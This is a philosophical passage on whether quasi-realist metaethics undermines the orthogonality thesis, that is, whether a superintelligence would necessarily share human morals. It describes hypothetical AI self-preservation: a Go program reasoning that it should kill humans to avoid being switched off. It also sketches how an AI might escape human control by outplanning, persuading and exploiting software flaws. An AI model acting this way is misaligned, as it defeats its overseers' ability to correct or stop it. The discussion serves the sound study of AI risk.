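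Streumer then imagines two communities that are alike in every way, except that expressivism is true of moral language in one and his reductive realism is true of it in the other. People who lived in one would struggle to find out which it was. Both communities have the same attitudes and call the same sentences true. If asked whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it, people in both would say no and mention something like the way it undermines trust. If asked how their moral words work, most would not understand the question, and the philosophers would disagree. Streumer suggests that the choice between the theories may be one for linguists, and perhaps not an important one.

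Realists who think that moral properties are not descriptive can instead conclude that, if the quasi-realist's methods can make even this crude theory sound objective, the methods may be flawed. Streumer acknowledges this response. He claims only that *if* the methods work for expressivists, they work for reductive realists too.

Streumer may also be too quick to call the difference unimportant. In the expressivist community, anyone who thinks that lying is wrong disapproves of it. In the other community, they only *believe* that they disapprove of it, and could be mistaken. Streumer expects such mistakes to be very rare, and thinks that the link between disapproval and action is loose enough to hide them anyway. That may well be true of human communities, but the orthogonality thesis covers every possible agent, including those much worse than we are at knowing what they disapprove of.

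## Can that kind of moral truth link what a system knows to what it wants?

A critic of the orthogonality thesis can use quasi-realist talk of moral truth and knowledge to build a new version of the motivating belief objection that doesn't need the moral facts realists believe in. A superintelligence here means any system far more intelligent than a human being.

1. It is true, and knowable, that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.
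2. A superintelligence would know truths like this one.
3. Whoever knows that an act is wrong is moved against it.
4. So a superintelligence would be moved against killing everyone to make paperclips.

A quasi-realist can hardly reject step 1, since it is the sort of thing quasi-realists want to be able to say. Step 3 also suits expressivists, who think that judging an act wrong partly consists in being against it. Blackburn allows for exceptions, such as people with deep depression, but those people once cared about morality, unlike a paperclip maximiser. A realist could still reject step 3 by adopting externalism.

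If the argument works, no superintelligence could care only about paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis would be hard to defend. But the argument doesn't show that anyone would be safe, because an agent can be motivated not to do something and still do it. Milgram's volunteers were motivated not to give shocks and gave them anyway. Most of the dispute is about step 2, and realists have argued over a similar claim for years.

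### Why would a clever machine never question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the narrower skill Bostrom had in mind. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but point out that the two claims then don't combine into a valid argument that AI could wipe us out.

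People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so Müller and Cannon expect that a system with superhuman general intelligence could too. They imagine a hugely improved program for playing the board game Go. According to the usual warnings, it might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

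They argue that a program that knows nothing beyond the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as electricity supplies and the people who might unplug it. They see no reason why a system that could do this would not also question the game itself. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out which objectives matter and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

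The example of the general helps Müller and Cannon less than they suppose, because she gives up one objective for the sake of another that she already has. A paperclip maximiser could do the same by closing an inefficient factory. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but that adult presumably cared about the child before the game began. To challenge the orthogonality thesis, they need a case in which intelligence alone makes someone stop wanting to win the war.

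In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains why such cases might be rare among machines. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and it will normally find that keeping its present goal leads to more. But a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts conservation as its goal, and offer to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

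Humans do seem to change what they care about for its own sake, even when they aren't under threat. Häggström suspects that this is because we are unclear about what our final goals are, if we have any. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) compares a machine's final goal to our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise by thinking about them. That seems right about oxygen, but many of the things people live for are more open to revision. Dung more convincingly suggests that humans and AI systems are so different that intelligence and goals might be independent in one and not in the other. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it could still be true even if no human could be a paperclip maximiser.

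Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular. If a machine stopped maximising paperclips because it had found something worthier, he would say that maximising paperclips had never been its final goal. This reply assumes that an intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents deny.

### Thoughts that a machine could consider but never accept

Häggström also distinguishes two things Müller and Cannon might mean when they ask why only some thoughts would be "accessible" to the Go player. A claim is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, so all the moral claims on Müller and Cannon's list are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can reduce strong accessibility, since a better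 reasoner finds it harder to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

He thinks the moral claims may be like the one about the moon. One such claim is that killing all humans has "negative utility", all else being equal. To a system that cares only about Go, he says, negative utility means winning fewer games. If all else is equal, killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, so the claim is false and an intelligent system would see that.

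An expressivist should not defend the orthogonality thesis in this way. If "bad" meant "bad for my goal", a human and a machine that disagreed about whether killing everyone is bad could both be right, which is the problem emotivists took care to avoid. A quasi-realist who thinks killing everyone is bad thinks this is true no matter who is considering it. So she needs another explanation of how a highly intelligent system could fail to reach a truth that most children have reached.

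An expressivist can distinguish moral conclusions from factual ones by asking what it takes to reach them. A system that concludes that the moon is made of rock changes how it represents the moon. To conclude that killing everyone is bad, it would have to come to oppose killing everyone. It can consider the claim without doing that, just as people can begin a sentence with "If lying is wrong" without disapproving of lying. It could also work out who accepts the claim, what they infer from it and which arguments would change their minds. On an expressivist account, then, the claim is weakly accessible to any superintelligence, but skill at prediction and planning doesn't guarantee that it is strongly accessible.

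### Häggström's tall order

Häggström also considers objective readings of the moral claims. The Go player could discover that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. He expects it to accept these conclusions and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about commandments or pleasure.

Häggström says that to get a different result, the critic needs three conditions to hold together: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent who learns it is compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". (He calls the second condition "moral cognitivism", a term philosophers normally use for the view that moral judgments are beliefs.) He doubts that all three conditions hold, but concedes that most of his defence would fail if they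 did.

People might not be safe even then. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that obeyed it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once discussed a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure.

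The four-step argument is meant to meet Häggström's conditions with weaker assumptions. It replaces objective moral truth with the quasi-realist's minimal kind and uses expressivism to explain why moral judgments motivate. Müller and Cannon suggest that a defender of orthogonality might have to say that all goals are equally good and that we can't even discuss which is better. In reply, Häggström mentions Blackburn, who rejects realism but is as certain as any realist that people mustn't stomp on babies. Expressivists don't have to say what Müller and Cannon suggest. But quasi-realism makes it no easier to meet the condition that intelligence brings moral knowledge, and may well make it harder.

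### What would the machine have to know?

A system that dealt with people would need to know a great deal about their morals, because it couldn't predict how they would respond to a threat, a bribe or a broken promise without knowing what they thought was wrong. This makes step 2 sound plausible, but "knows that killing is wrong" can mean two quite different things.

| What the system has | Do prediction and planning require it? | Does it involve being against killing? |
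|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people call wrong, why they do so and how they will react | Often, if it deals with people | No |
| Its own well-founded judgment that killing is wrong | Nobody has shown that they do | Yes, according to expressivists |

Historians of witch trials often know exactly what the judges counted as evidence of witchcraft. They can predict the verdict in a case they haven't read about, even though they don't believe in witches. A paperclip maximiser could likewise predict which killings people would judge wrong without judging them wrong itself. Predicting verdicts in this way is the achievement in the first row of the table, and step 3 is false of it.

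Step 3 is plausible for the achievement in the second row, which is also what quasi-realists mean by moral knowledge. On their accounts, we credit someone with knowing that killing is wrong only if we share their verdict and trust the way they reached it. The person must therefore have reached the verdict, which expressivists think involves being against killing. So the claim in step 2, that a superintelligence would *know* that killing everyone is wrong, already implies the conclusion that it would be against killing everyone. Anyone who doubts step 4 has the same reason to doubt step 2.

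The realist's version isn't circular in this way. Realists think moral knowledge is knowledge of a kind of fact, and there is some independent reason to expect an intelligent system to discover facts. Quasi-realists can also say that a superintelligence would know the moral truth, but they have given up the realist theory that made this claim plausible.

The critic might reply that a system without good moral judgment wouldn't deserve the name "superintelligence". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest", and ethics is surely one of them. If we use the word this way, step 2 is true by definition. But an engineer who has built a system that can outplan everyone she knows would then have to find out whether it is against killing before she could call it a superintelligence. The definition doesn't help her find out,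 and if it isn't against killing, the system can still outplan her.

Müller and Cannon would say that the wider sense of "intelligence" is the one that matters, because only a generally intelligent system could escape human control. That requirement seems too strong. To escape, a system would have to be better than people at the skills that control depends on, such as planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. Understanding what its opponents thought was right would often help the system, but it is much less clear how agreeing with them would.

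### Two senses of "belief"

A similar change of meaning can make quasi-realists seem to contradict themselves. Because they call moral judgments beliefs, they may appear to face again the conflict between cognitivism, motivational internalism and Humean psychology that expressivism was meant to resolve.

Sinclair (2006), in *The Moral Belief Problem*, separates two senses of "belief". A minimal belief is any state of mind that people express by sincerely asserting a sentence, provided that the sentence has standards of correct use and can go after "if", "not" and similar words. A robust belief has some further property. The first property Sinclair considers, being open to criticism for failing to match the world, doesn't separate the two. People also criticise moral judgments by the standards of moral discussion, and for a minimalist, failing to match the world just means failing to meet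 those standards.

Sinclair appeals to function instead. People use their beliefs like maps, to find their way around, because they take those beliefs to match the world. Matching the world is therefore the function of robust beliefs. Sinclair doesn't think a thing's function has to come from its history. If you use a mallet to break open a chocolate egg, breaking the egg is its function at the time, whatever mallets were invented for. His account can therefore cover states of a machine, which needn't have evolved.

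An expressivist who accepts internalism and Hume's view of ordinary beliefs can now sort out the three claims.

| Claim | "Belief" as minimal belief | "Belief" as robust belief |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments are beliefs | True | False |
| Beliefs alone cannot motivate | False, because moral judgments are beliefs in this sense | True |
| Moral judgments bring some motivation | True | True |

Whether "belief" means minimal or robust belief, one of the claims is false. They can all seem true because readers naturally take the first claim to be about minimal beliefs and the second to be about robust ones. Read that way, the claims are also consistent.

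Appealing to the truth of "Killing is wrong" may not settle whether a person who accepts it has a belief in the full sense. Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994) argue in *Minimalism and truth aptness* that even if truth is minimal, being *capable* of truth is not. On their view, a sentence can be true or false only if it can be used to express a belief, and a belief is a state with a particular role in a person's thought and action. Studying the grammar of moral sentences can't tell us whether moral judgments play that role, because that is a question about minds. Sinclair applies the word "true" more freely than they do, but he agrees that well-behaved grammar leaves open whether moral judgments have the function of matching the world.

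The four-step argument needs a state that intelligence delivers and that also motivates. We have good reason to think that intelligence delivers robust beliefs, at least about matters that affect a system's plans, because planning depends on states that match the world. Expressivists have good reason to think that moral judgments motivate, because they take them to be attitudes and call them beliefs only in the minimal sense. But the first reason doesn't show that intelligence delivers those attitudes, and the second doesn't show that robust beliefs motivate. A critic who believes in besires can say that moral judgments are robust beliefs that also motivate, but her argument would then depend on an anti-Humean theory of mind and not on quasi-realism.

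### When does a judgment count as moral?

Dung reaches a similar conclusion without assuming expressivism. He grants the critic moral realism, moral knowledge and the strongest kind of internalism, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Realism and internalism are both common views among specialists in metaethics. Dung reports that 65% of those who took part in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

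He then considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. One of them might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists accept that there could be such a professor, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. They might say that she uses "ought" to mean what other people think she ought to do, or that she hasn't fully grasped the concept.

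Dung applies this to a machine that says "Killing is wrong" and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it didn't make a genuine moral judgment when it spoke. "This is not comforting," he writes. Weaker forms of internalism help the critic even less. For example, if moral judgments motivate only psychologically normal people, a machine might make them sincerely and still not be motivated by them.

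A realist can reply that if there are moral facts, and the machine isn't genuinely judging that killing is wrong, then there seems to be a fact it has failed to grasp. Dung thinks the machine fails because it lacks the right kind of motivation, which has nothing to do with its intelligence. But a realist who thinks that motivation comes from seeing the facts clearly will say that the machine hasn't seen them clearly, and that a superintelligence would have. On her view, internalism is a claim about how moral facts affect people who understand them, as well as about when a judgment counts as moral.

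Expressivists can use Dung's reply without facing this difficulty. They agree that the machine hasn't made the judgment, but they don't have to say that it has overlooked a feature of killing. The machine knows what killing is and what people think of it, but it isn't against killing. So although expressivists seem to make internalism easier to accept, they make it less useful to a critic of the orthogonality thesis.

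### Would a better reasoner have better morals?

The critic can say that this treats moral judgments too much like tastes. People argue about morality, and some are better at it than others. Blackburn and Gibbard tried to show that moral judgments obey logic. If these judgments do, a system that reasons better than we do should also be better at moral reasoning.

Some of this is certainly right. Suppose a system disapproves of causing pain and thinks that fish feel none. If it learns that they do, it will come to disapprove of some ways of fishing. A more intelligent system would make such discoveries sooner and notice more of its own inconsistencies. If it started with roughly decent values, it might well become a better moral judge than any human.

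The critic needs the same to happen to a system that starts somewhere else. Suppose a machine accepts these two claims:

- Only paperclips matter.
- If only paperclips matter, it is all right to kill everyone to make them.

The machine can't consistently accept both of these claims and reject the conclusion that it is all right to kill everyone. Most people who saw this would give up the first claim at once, because they are much surer that mass murder is wrong than of any theory about paperclips. The machine has no objection to the conclusion, so it can accept it and stay consistent. Logic rules out the same combinations of claims for both, but it doesn't determine which claim to give up.

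Dung also points out that the orthogonality thesis claims that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of skill at moral reasoning. So he can allow that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what people ought to do, and at writing papers on ethics, without caring about any of it. An expressivist would put this a little differently, because on their view working out what people ought to do partly involves caring. They would say the machine could be the best in the world at finding out what follows from a set of moral views, including views it doesn't hold.

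### If moral judgments were beliefs in every respect

The critic can also use quasi-realists' own claims against them. Quasi-realists call moral judgments beliefs, and some of them knowledge, so they can't exempt moral judgments from the claim that intelligent systems acquire true beliefs. If moral judgments are like other beliefs in every respect, intelligent systems should acquire the true ones too.

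This objection is fair against a quasi-realist who recognises no difference between moral judgments and other beliefs. In *Propositional clothing and belief*, Sinclair argues that such a position would be self-refuting. If a belief were whatever state people express with sentences that behave like statements, moral judgments would be beliefs in the only sense there is, and expressivism would be false. Sinclair rejects this view of belief, and a quasi-realist should too. She can still use the words "belief", "true" and "know" when she talks about morality, but she has to keep some difference between what moral judgments do and what other beliefs do.

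She already distinguishes her theory from realism by claiming that she can explain people's moral judgments without mentioning moral facts. That claim also gives her the difference she needs here. If Maria's neighbours disapprove of cruelty, their upbringing and their sympathy for animals explain why, and their disapproval explains what they do about it. A system could therefore predict everything they did without judging anything to be wrong. Beliefs about wire are different, because a paperclip maximiser without them would make few paperclips.

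So the quasi-realist has a principled reason to think that intelligence produces factual beliefs more reliably than moral ones. But this reason holds only if moral judgments never help anyone find out facts, and there is a well-known argument that they sometimes do.

### From disapproval to the fate of liars

In *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking* (2002), the philosopher Cian Dorr asks us to consider this argument:

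1. If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.

A man called Edgar accepts the first premise because a source he has reason to trust told him so. He thinks that lying isn't wrong, and he has no opinion about what happens to liars when they die. Then he reads some moral philosophy, changes his mind about lying and concludes that the souls of liars will be punished. That seems reasonable. But according to expressivists, when he changed his mind about lying, only his attitude to it changed. On their view, he has formed a belief about the afterlife because he came to disapprove of lying, and that looks like wishful thinking.

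*How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking* (Schroeder 2009) presents the problem as a dilemma. If expressivists call Edgar's inference irrational, they condemn what seems to be good reasoning. If they call it rational, they seem to approve of drawing conclusions about the world from something like a desire.

Schroeder doesn't think that solving the Frege-Geach problem would be enough to solve the wishful thinking problem. A solution would explain why Edgar can't coherently accept both premises and reject the conclusion, but not why he is justified in believing the conclusion, when he could also restore coherence by dropping a premise. Someone who says "If the moon is made of green cheese, I'm a billy goat" would take back the conditional if he found cheese on the moon. Others take the wishful thinking problem less seriously. Budolfson (2011), in *Non-cognitivism and rational inference*, thinks that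 Dorr confuses two notions of evidence, and Guan, in *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism*, argues that the problem isn't independent of the Frege-Geach problem.

Two replies appeal to ordinary evidence that Edgar might have. David Enoch suggests that when Edgar comes to disapprove of lying, he can notice his disapproval and treat it as evidence for the conclusion. Edgar would also need grounds for believing "If I disapprove of lying, the souls of liars will be punished", but Enoch thinks that anyone with good grounds for the first premise would have grounds for this too. Schroeder objects that the same reasoning would entitle people to believe that acts are wrong exactly when they disapprove of them, which would be absurdly arrogant. People can also be mistaken about what they disapprove of, for instance if a persuasive therapist has misled them.

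James Lenman looks for evidence in Edgar's reasons for changing his mind about lying. Patterson's *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem* sets out Lenman's main example, about a man who never breaks the Ten Commandments. Suppose Maria knows this about him and thinks that acts are wrong if and only if they break a commandment. She infers that if lustful looks are wrong, he never gives any. Then she learns that lustful looks break a commandment, decides that they are wrong and concludes that he never gives any. She didn't need the moral judgment, because her conclusion follows from two non-moral facts, that lustful looks break a commandment and that he never breaks one.

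Patterson replies that having good evidence is different from basing a belief on it. If Maria actually reasoned by way of her disapproval, her belief still rests partly on an attitude, even though she could have reached it by a better route. This is a reasonable objection to Lenman's defence. Schroeder also worries that there may not be a better route in every case where the inference seems rational.

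Dorr's problem is usually raised against expressivists, but a critic of the orthogonality thesis can use it too. If Edgar learned something about the afterlife by changing his mind about lying, then a machine that never judged anything to be wrong might miss some facts, and moral judgment would be part of being good at prediction.

The machine wouldn't have to lose much predictive ability. Gibbard holds that two acts can't differ in whether we ought to do them unless they also differ in some factual way. So if every wrong act leads to punishment, those acts have factual features that go along with the punishment, and a good predictor could look for them directly. More simply, it could try to find out what Edgar's source counted as wrong. It would be at a disadvantage only if it had to rely on a conditional like Edgar's and couldn't discover what lay behind it. Even then, it would have a reason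 to find out about wrongness to improve its predictions. Expressivists think it couldn't do that just by deciding to, any more than you can come to disapprove of singing because somebody offers you a prize for disapproving.

Expressivists' attempts to *solve* the problem may help the critic more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark van Roojen argues that expressivists need to explain how an attitude such as disapproval can fit a person's evidence well or badly. If Edgar's new attitude is a proper response to evidence, it can justify a belief about liars. But the more his disapproval responds to evidence as a belief would, the weaker the Humean case that it isn't a belief. It also becomes less obvious that a system excellent at handling evidence could leave its attitudes unchanged.

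An expressivist can still say that the suffering a practice causes is evidence in favour of disapproving of it, and in saying so she expresses a norm she accepts. A paperclip maximiser could know as much about the suffering as she does, and use that knowledge to predict what the victims would do next, without ever treating the suffering as a reason to stop.

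## Is a coherent agent with monstrous goals mistaken?

Häggström thinks his Go-playing machine would be right to deny that killing all humans has "negative utility", since killing them wouldn't make it lose any games. He doesn't regard this narrowness as stupidity, because the machine knows what it wants, while people try out one goal after another partly because they don't. His closest human comparison is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

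If "utility" means only the score the machine gives to outcomes, people horrified by the killing can agree with Häggström, just as a historian can agree that a massacre did no harm to a general's career. But Müller and Cannon meant the claim to be ethical, and Häggström expects some readers to complain that he has assumed subjectivism.

A quasi-realist can call the machine's goal bad, not just bad for us, without becoming a moral realist. She opposes killing everyone whether or not the killer sees anything wrong with it.

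### "True for the machine"

If the machine makes no judgments about what to do, its actions may still be dreadful, but it has no moral opinion that could be mistaken. Suppose, though, that it judges that it is all right to kill everyone. Someone might say that this judgment is false for us but true for the machine.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, imagines two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. A relativist offers them this kind of compromise by suggesting that it is wrong-for-one and all-right-for-the-other, which would leave them nothing to argue about.

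The phrase "true for the machine" is also ambiguous. Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, holds that thinking a normative judgment true is agreeing with it and thinking it false is disagreeing with it. Someone who says that the judgment "it is all right to kill everyone" is true for the machine may only mean that the machine accepts it, and the judgment could still be false. If they mean that the judgment really is true, they are agreeing with it themselves.

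In 1999 Blackburn defended quasi-realism at length against the relativist view that all ways of living are equally good and every ethical judgment is as true as any other. For a quasi-realist, that view is itself an ethical opinion, and an unattractive one, because it treats a society that keeps slaves as no worse than one that has freed them. Sensibility theory holds that moral properties are real but that we can understand them only through human responses, much as we understand colours. Blackburn thought it was more exposed to relativism than quasi-realism because it needed a more substantial notion of truth.

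The philosopher Simon Kirchin agreed that relativism threatens quasi-realism less than it first appears, but thought it remained something of a threat. He also argued that truth matters less to the dispute than Blackburn supposed, so sensibility theorists can resist relativism in much the same way. If Kirchin is right, critics of relativism need not be expressivists. But a quasi-realist can still reject relativism, and so can the machine, if it makes ethical judgments. It can then say that people are simply wrong to object to its plans.

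### Could we be the ones who are wrong?

On Blackburn's account, when Maria admits that one of her moral views could be mistaken, she accepts that some improvement in her outlook might change her mind. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, conceded in 2007 that this explains many of our concerns about moral error. He thinks it fails when a view is mistaken but stable, meaning that no change its holder would count as an improvement would lead them to give it up. He calls this fundamental error. His argument goes roughly as follows:

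1. Maria can think that one of her moral views is mistaken only by thinking that some improvement would lead her to give it up.
2. If the view is stable, no improvement would do that.
3. So she can't make sense of the thought that a stable view of hers is mistaken.
4. She can easily think that a stable view of her brother's is mistaken, because she only has to disagree with it.

Maria therefore seems to have a guarantee against fundamental error that her brother lacks. Blackburn himself called it "unpardonably smug" to think oneself immune to error in a way that others are not.

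Maria might answer that she can never be sure which of her views are stable. Lenman thinks this uncertainty would keep her humble for practical purposes, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry, because she still knows in advance that if a view of hers is stable, it is right.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had conflated two ideas. The first is that a moral view is true if no improvement would undermine it. The second is that it is true if nothing its holder would *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Only the second gives Maria a guarantee, and Blackburn accepts only the first. He can therefore allow that some changes would improve Maria even though she would resist them.

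Blackburn can distinguish between a change that would improve an agent and a change the agent would recognise as an improvement. This lets him admit that he could be wrong about what matters, and also say that a paperclip maximiser is wrong. The maximiser judges every possible change by the number of paperclips that would result, so nothing it would recognise as an improvement would undermine its goal. If that were enough for truth, the maximiser would be right about what matters. But Blackburn can say that it would be a better agent if it cared about people, whether or not it would agree.

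Lenman doesn't think the reply goes far enough. Suppose Maria and her brother disagree, and everyone whose outlook she admires, or could ever come to admire, agrees with her. Lenman can't see what she would be thinking if she thought her brother might still be right.

Perhaps Maria could think of a woman who grew up in a cult and regards becoming more obedient as moral progress. An outsider can see that the woman is wrong about what counts as an improvement, and Maria can wonder whether she is in a similar position. This doubt is real but vague, and as soon as she tries to say what she might be missing, she has to rely on the standards she already has.

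Lenman himself answers that smugness is a fault in how people discuss moral questions. The opposite fault is having no confidence in one's convictions, and a sensible person avoids both. He admits he is fairly smug about the wrongness of torture, but remembers that people in the past were just as sure of moral views he rejects. Reciprocity is what matters to him, so Maria shouldn't expect her brother to be more willing to change his mind than she is. A quasi-realist can follow that rule as well as anyone else.

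This is good advice about arguing, but Egan asked whether a quasi-realist can even think that she is fundamentally wrong. Lenman's answer is more or less that she can't. He says moral truth, as expressivists understand it, isn't objective enough for anyone to be cut off from it in that way. He worries more that people might be cut off from each other.

### Innocent mistakes

Gibbard approaches other people's mistakes through planning. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, illustrates this with a holiday. Suppose Maria's brother plans to go to the shore because an adviser he trusts recommended it. Maria thinks that the thing to do in his position is go to the mountains, and that his adviser is no good. She can still see that it made sense for him to follow advice he trusted. His mistake is innocent because his plan is reasonable in one way and wrong in another.

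The philosopher Steve Daskal argued in 2009 that Gibbard's theory doesn't allow for this. If Maria has a reason to ignore the adviser when she plans for being her brother, she seems to have the same reason to ignore the adviser when she plans how to make that plan. Kurth answers that Maria can remain confident in her own view while working out what to do if she lost that confidence. She might decide that she would then follow the adviser her brother trusts, and so understand his plan without sharing it.

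Daskal's other, harder example is Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder and would take advice only from an idealised version of himself, who likes murder just as much. On Gibbard's theory, judging what Mortis ought to do means planning what to do if one were Mortis. Daskal thinks that anyone who does this must plan to murder, since nothing in Mortis's mind would let him see what is wrong with it. If so, Gibbard cannot say that Mortis is mistaken.

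But planning for being Mortis is different from predicting what one would do as Mortis. Maria can plan to leave people alone if she is Mortis, however much he would hate to. Kurth considers a reply like this but isn't sure it works, because Gibbard says little about how to plan for being someone who can't see how monstrous his own preferences are. He therefore grants Daskal's claim about the plan for the sake of argument.

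Kurth's solution is to assess the planner as well as the plan. People make plans together and rely on one another's advice, so they need to know whom to trust. According to Kurth, Gibbard requires a trustworthy judge to have a statistically normal mental constitution as well as being calm and well informed, because the ideally coherent Caligula could be calm and well informed too. Mortis doesn't have a normal constitution, so other people can disregard his judgments entirely, which Gibbard calls taking a "parochial stance" towards him. They can then say among themselves that he is mistaken, though Kurth thinks that saying it to Mortis would only be browbeating.

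Kurth notices a problem with the appeal to normality but sets it aside, which is whether people like Caligula would be the trustworthy ones if they outnumbered everyone else. The problem is more pressing for machines because they can be copied. If a normal mind were simply the most common kind, a paperclip maximiser could become a good judge of how to live by making enough copies of itself.

Gibbard could avoid this by tying "normal" to the way human minds are. But then our reason for trusting human minds would have to be that we endorse how they respond to things such as suffering, not that they are common. Gibbard more or less admits this in a passage that Kurth quotes from *Thinking How to Live*, where he says that any satisfactory account of the right kind of mental constitution will "settle by fiat basic controversies over how to plan".

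### Did evolution get us to the moral truth?

Street, who defended the man indifferent to future Tuesdays, thinks that values depend on the valuer's attitudes. Kurth reports that she must therefore say the ideally coherent Caligula isn't making a mistake, though she can still call him despicable. Quasi-realists go further and hold that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. In 2011 Street argued that this exposes them to a problem she had raised for moral realists in 2006. Skarsaune writes in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that it takes "steady epistemic nerves" to be a moral realist, and Street's argument is one reason.

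Street's argument starts from the fact that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that cared about their own survival and their children tended to leave more descendants than those that didn't. Suppose there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Street asks whether evolution tended to push people's values towards those truths.

If evolution pushed our values towards the moral truth, someone should be able to explain how. Street rejects as "scientifically indefensible" the obvious explanation that our ancestors did better because they could detect moral truths. Caring about children helps a family line to survive whether or not children really matter. If evolution did not push our values towards the truth, they would be right only by a remarkable coincidence, and we should probably conclude that we are hopeless at recognising moral truth.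 A quasi-realist could escape the dilemma by giving up the claim that moral truth is independent of us, but quasi-realism was meant largely to preserve that claim.

In *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, Blackburn examines what people mean when they say that some moral truths don't depend on opinion. He discusses two of Street's characters, Ann and Ben. Ben thinks it would be wrong to kick dogs even if everyone approved of it. Ann, who grew up in a less sentimental culture, thinks it would be fine even if everyone disapproved. They agree that some moral truths don't depend on opinion, but each reaches that view by judging imagined situations by their own values. Blackburn denies that this commits either of them to a moral truth that might lie completely beyond human reach. He calls belief in such a truth "Cartesian realism", because it resembles Descartes's thought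 that a demon might be deceiving him about everything, and he says quasi-realism was never meant to imitate it.

Blackburn thinks we should ask about each of our values separately whether evolution led us to moral truth. He is sure that happiness is better than misery, and evolution helped to make him value it more, so in this case it led him to a truth. He thinks much the same about sympathy, fairness and keeping promises. Some people find in Nietzsche the idea that sympathy is bad. Blackburn can try to take this idea seriously and worry about it for a while, but he would probably conclude that anyone who really believed it was a monster or a poser.

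Street had expected this kind of reply, and thinks that values differ from physical objects. We can explain why animals evolved to notice logs by pointing out that animals that trip over them get hurt, which depends on there being logs. But the usual explanation of why people value survival doesn't depend on survival being valuable. Blackburn accepts the difference but thinks Street is looking for support in the wrong place. He compares moral thought to Otto Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to repair at sea while standing on the planks they aren't replacing, because we can only examine our values by relying on other values.

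He also argues that Street faces the same problem. She allows that people can correct their values by using some to criticise others, so she must accept that something could be wrong even though she or her group thinks otherwise. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks the mere possibility of moral error leads to scepticism. But Street can answer that, on her view, moral truth is independent only of people's present opinions, not of everything they value.

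Blackburn's method is reasonable, but it would reassure almost anyone who used it. A paperclip maximiser that made value judgments could reason that more paperclips are better than fewer, that its designers had made it value paperclips, and that in doing so they had led it to a truth. Blackburn would say that it was wrong about paperclips all along. He is entitled to say so, but the machine has no reason of its own to agree.

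### The part that luck plays

In the 2009 lecture, Gibbard also asks why natural selection, which in effect designs organisms to spread their genes, would have given us the ability to know good from evil. He begins his answer with the function of words like "ought", which is to direct action. Creatures that evolved to act intelligently would have evolved concepts that do this. That explains why people think about what they ought to do, but not why their conclusions would be correct. Gibbard mentions headhunters, who also have views about what to do and think it glorious to kill people for their heads.

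Gibbard replied to Street in the same volume as her 2011 paper, and Lenman summarises the reply. Gibbard distinguishes "vast" from "tempered" realism. A vast realist treats moral judgments as indicators of separate facts, as a thermometer reading indicates the temperature, and so has to explain why our judgments are better indicators than those of "exotic peoples". A tempered realist has standards for when to trust a moral judgment, but doesn't treat it fully as an indicator of an independent fact. Gibbard thinks that quasi-realists need to imitate only tempered realism, and that they can explain better than tempered realists can why moral judgments are not indicators of this kind.

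Gibbard's theory gives him a reason to relax the standards, though he may seem to have relaxed them just enough to escape Street's dilemma. He thinks moral judgments restrict what we may coherently plan, and we don't usually expect plans to measure something, as thermometers do.

His answer still leaves a good deal to luck. In another passage that Kurth quotes from *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard says that without the right kind of mental constitution, "all the epistemic virtues in the world" won't lead a person to correct judgments. Nobody chooses the mental constitution they start with, so a person who judges well must have been lucky as well as careful. Some moral realists accept that they have been lucky in a similar way, but say they are more certain that torture is wrong than of any principle that would require them to doubt it.

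Most human beings may have shared much of this luck, since they began with broadly similar feelings, but a mind with a different origin may not have begun with them. If reaching the moral truth depends on starting with suitable attitudes, such a mind has no assurance of reaching it, however well it reasons. Street similarly says that making a badly mistaken set of values more coherent doesn't stop it being badly mistaken. She meant this as a warning to quasi-realists about their own values, but they can say the same about a paperclip maximiser.

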